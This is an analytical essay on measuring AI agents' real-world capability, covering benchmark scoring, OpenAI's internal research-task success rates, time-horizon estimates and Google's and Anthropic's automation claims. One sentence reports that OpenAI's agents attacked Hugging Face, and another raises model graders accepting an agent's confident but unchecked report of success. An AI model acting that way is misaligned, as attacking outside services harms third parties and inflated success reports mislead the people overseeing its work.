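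Agents have scored 20.6% on OSWorld 2.0 when only fully completed tasks count, and 72.6% when partial credit is included. Both figures could describe the same performance, since an agent that finished 20.6% of the tasks and earned about two thirds of the credit on each of the others would score 72.6% with partial credit. The difference between the two scores is therefore not evidence that agents became three and a half times as good.

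Suppose an agent has to copy ten invoice totals from emails into a spreadsheet and submit their sum through a website. If it misreads one total, nine entries are correct but the sum is wrong. Partial credit would help track progress by showing that the agent had nearly succeeded, but the accounts department would still have submitted the wrong amount.

Longer tasks alone could explain why an agent that is reliable on the first version does badly on the second. If an agent completes 20.6% of tasks that take 250 steps, and its errors are independent and never repaired, it makes an error in about 0.6% of steps. At that rate, it would complete 83% of tasks that take 30 steps. Consistent with this, *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) notes that specialised agents have saturated the simpler, single-app tasks of AndroidWorld, a phone-use benchmark.

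Agents still seem worse at office software than at METR's tasks of the same length. METR's fitted curve for Claude Opus 4.5 predicts about 66% success on a 1.6-hour task, more than three times the full-completion score on OSWorld. The comparison is approximate because 1.6 hours is the median length of OSWorld's tasks, and individual tasks vary.

The tools an agent has also affect its score. The main official results for OSWorld 2.0 typically come from agents that only click, drag and type on the screen. *LongHorizon-Harness* describes a system that can also run shell commands on the same machine, so it can read a file directly instead of scrolling through it. The paper's tests used the same Qwen model as the agent, part of the evaluator and the simulated user who answers the agent's questions. A fair comparison over time would keep the tools, the evaluator and the scoring rule the same.

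### OpenAI's own research tasks

AI companies can observe agents on work that matters to them, without writing a test first. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) reports how coding agents performed on tasks given to them by the company's researchers. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether each task had succeeded, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably have needed. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group.

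A follow-up in November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled *The jagged frontier*, reports how often agents succeeded on their own:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI had said in September that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That claim is compatible with a 35% success rate on much shorter tasks, because the intern works under human direction. Descriptions of an agent's ability depend heavily on whether people may help it.

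The classifier makes these rates less realistic than they appear. In the September analysis, OpenAI included only tasks whose outcomes it could determine. If it did the same for the November figures, they also favour work whose success is relatively easy to establish. They still cover far messier work than a benchmark does, since the researchers wrote the requests for their own purposes.

According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), OpenAI also warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. If hypothetical agents succeeded on 60% of routine tasks and 10% of difficult ones, raising the share of routine tasks from 26% to 72% would raise their overall success rate from 23% to 46% without any improvement in the agents. A shift that large seems unlikely, particularly because OpenAI found in September that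 researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks. If the tasks became harder, the rates understate how much the agents improved.

### Success rates by type of task

The averages combine very different results. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) adds the rates for technical questions and for building environments to those in OpenAI's summary:

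| Type of task | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for systems that run models for users | 25% |

Success rates vary similarly across broader categories. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives August-to-October success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

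Code is near the bottom here and communication near the top, the opposite of what we would expect if agents were simply good at verifiable tasks and bad at everything else. The coding tasks may be longer or harder, since the breakdown doesn't control for length. Failure may also be easier to detect when a serving system crashes than when a message reads well but misses the point. Being able to check results helps agents improve, but it also exposes mistakes that nobody would notice in other kinds of work.

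Changes in how OpenAI's researchers seek help support the high score for technical questions, since people rarely stop asking colleagues unless they have a good enough alternative. OpenAI reports fewer posts in one of the main internal channels where researchers ask other teams for technical help, and knows of no other human-run channel that the questions moved to. Several teams also saw attendance fall at the sessions they held to help colleagues with experiments, and one team stopped holding them.

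### More agents at work

The researchers' use of agents has grown much faster than the success rates. In May, agents worked about four hours a day for each OpenAI researcher. By October, they worked about 46 hours a day for each. At the prices OpenAI charges its customers, the median researcher used about $600 worth of agents a day in mid-August and $2,400 in October. The top 10% used at least $23,000 worth a day.

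More than two thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once by mid-October, and over a tenth ran at least 16. Nobody can check every step of 16 agents, so this suggests growing autonomy. It is weaker evidence that each agent achieves more, because a researcher can start several agents on the same problem and discard most of the results.

OpenAI asked its research staff what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. In another poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer using a model from 2024, according to Infobae. These trades were hypothetical, and METR's trial with programmers showed that people can badly misjudge how much time AI saves them. Still, the answers make it implausible that researchers use agents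 only because the company encourages it.

None of this has visibly changed how fast OpenAI's models improve. On the company's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, its models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI's own estimate for the industry since late 2024 is 14 points a year. The two periods differ, and a gap of 2.4 points is small next to the elevenfold increase in agent time. More experiments may be waiting for the same computers, or the benefits may take months to reach a finished model. OpenAI could also have delayed its progress by pausing some training in the summer, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

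### Horizons of nine and twelve minutes

Naam argues that forecasts should use figures like OpenAI's instead of extrapolated benchmarks. The matched comparison gives gaps of 33 and 41 times. He also compares the companies' internal results with the estimated 80% horizon of the best model available on 1 September. That estimate, 26.7 hours, is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's. The internal horizons would then be about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google, while the matched estimates for the same models would be between six and seven hours.

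The matched gap is the fairer measure because the 133-fold difference combines the gap between benchmarks and real work with the gap between the best model and the one a company was using. Naam also includes *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress, whose projections were 111 and 114 times as long as the internal horizons. Those ratios are evidence only about the scenario, because a forecast can be wrong even if the benchmark behind it is sound.

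Naam discusses the objection that the capability index may be a poor way to estimate a time horizon. That is a serious problem for exact ratios. The two conversions for Claude Mythos Preview, for example, gave 87 hours and about 40 hours. But an error of about a factor of two is far too small to remove a 33-fold gap.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. This could matter for the 133-fold gap if a more advanced company's agents do as well on real work as on benchmarks. It can't explain the matched gaps, because those compare each company's model with that company's internal results. Naam uses little Anthropic data because the company has not published task results as detailed as OpenAI's, so outsiders can't check whether its agents have longer horizons on real work.

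Impossible tasks could explain a larger part of the gap. Suppose 15% of the requests at OpenAI were impossible because a file was missing or an idea couldn't work. An agent would then need to succeed on 94% of the possible requests to reach 80% overall. On a curve like METR's, the horizon at 94% is roughly four to eight times shorter than at 80%, so adjusting for impossible requests would shrink a gap of 33 times to between four and eight times. METR removes broken tasks from its collection where it can, but researchers regularly ask for things that turn out to be impossible. An employer has to deal with those requests too, so the lower figure may be suitable for planning work but not for judging an agent's ability.

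### Is real work also improving more slowly?

OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check of Naam's claim that the gap is widening. Agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than on two-to-four-hour tasks in March, so the length of task they could handle at the same success rate more than doubled in seven months.

A curve of the form METR uses gives a more precise estimate. The table places the two groups at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the midpoints of their ranges on a logarithmic scale, and calculates the horizons that would reproduce the success rates:

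| Horizon implied by OpenAI's rates | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 h 13 min | 5 months |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

Based on the same four numbers, growth is therefore rapid at one threshold and very slow at the other. At 50% success, the doubling time is five months, which is longer than the 3.6 months in METR's November update but shorter than its long-run figure of about six and a half months. That would be a moderate difference in the rate of progress, in addition to a large difference in level.

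The 80% figures are close to the 12 minutes in Naam's comparison and agree with his finding of slow growth. But they are far shorter than the shortest tasks in this calculation. If the October success rate on the longer tasks had been 32% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 28 minutes and its doubling time about six months. Doing slightly worse on long tasks would have made the agents look more reliable on short ones because of the curve's shape. Measuring how often agents succeed on tasks of 10 to 30 minutes would avoid this problem.

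The evidence from OpenAI therefore supports Naam's view of how much agents can do better than his view of how fast they are improving. Growth at 50% success appears somewhat slower than on METR's tasks, but data from two dates with a changing mix of tasks can't establish this. Someone who needs dependable work has more reason to share his view, because these figures don't show the 80% horizon rising quickly.

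### Google's eleven-hour run

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) says that AI has not significantly accelerated the company's AI research and development as a whole, though it is automating some components while people remain involved. That contrasts with the doubling METR estimated at Anthropic. Google may be getting less out of its agents, or it may be using a stricter standard for acceleration of the whole process.

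An agent can run for hours and still have a short horizon, as one internal test at Google shows. Xataka's *Gemini 4 Argon es la nueva bestia de Google para el trabajo* reports that Argon worked for 11 hours on a software project of about 205,000 lines and proposed six ways to make it faster. Google's reviewers rejected four because they might cause faults or offered little benefit. The other two cut the time needed to prepare long sessions in memory by about 40% and the package's loading time by 21%.

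This agent was probably worth running, even though it was right only a third of the time, far short of an 80% threshold. People could review six proposals quickly, and the rejected ones did no harm. If the agent had applied all six changes without review, the result could have been worse than leaving the project alone.

Google's own employees disagree about how well Argon's scores predict its usefulness. *Gemini 4 míří k uživatelům. Uvnitř Googlu ale budí pochybnosti a rozpaky*, an iDNES.cz article relaying a Bloomberg report, says some of them consider the model uneven at programming, particularly at building websites and apps. Others think Google has caught up with its rivals. The doubters are anonymous, but their complaints fit the gap between tests and work that Naam describes. Mowshowitz also complains, in *Gemini 4 Argon* on thezvi, that the safety report changes which older Gemini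 model it compares Argon with, so that Argon always comes out ahead. This makes the report a poor source for measuring progress between models.

### Who leads the research

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share was 26% in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. This share can't be compared with OpenAI's 46%, which is a success rate on tasks that researchers chose to hand over. An agent could succeed at nearly half of those tasks and still lead very little of the company's work.

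Part of the index's steep rise could come from where Anthropic set the threshold for counting a project as led by Claude. If Claude was already doing most of the work on many projects in February, a moderate improvement could have moved many of them past that threshold. Anthropic also used its own models to rate the projects. Those models may rate work by another copy of Claude too highly, or accept an agent's confident report of success without checking it. Human researchers could test for this by rating a sample of the same projects without seeing the model's ratings.

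Even if the 26% figure is correct, Claude's share of the work would not by itself explain a large speed-up. If that share took no human time and people did the remaining 74% at the old speed, the company would work at most 1.35 times as fast. For a larger speed-up, AI would also have to speed up the work that people still lead.

Human experts judged agents more harshly in a small study from July 2026. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome.

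The original authors knew the problems better than almost anyone, which made them demanding judges, but they may have been biased because they had already chosen their own approach. Two papers are also too few to estimate a success rate, and no human team attempted the same questions for comparison. Still, the study separates two abilities that the company figures combine. The agents could build and run the experiments but failed to produce research that an expert would accept.

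OpenAI's researchers describe a similar division of work. Those who worked on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 18 November, they said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One researcher said Codex had identified key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers who worked on later training and on safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named for both models.

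These accounts rely on a few people's memories, and it is hard to say who came up with an idea during a long exchange. But they are among the few reports that compare where ideas came from across successive models, so it would be worth repeating the interviews for each release. Some of OpenAI's researchers say that agents still lack research taste and produce sloppy work that people must check closely before using it at scale. One pre-training researcher thought they were better than the agents at recognising which ideas deserved attention, but had no confidence that this would last.
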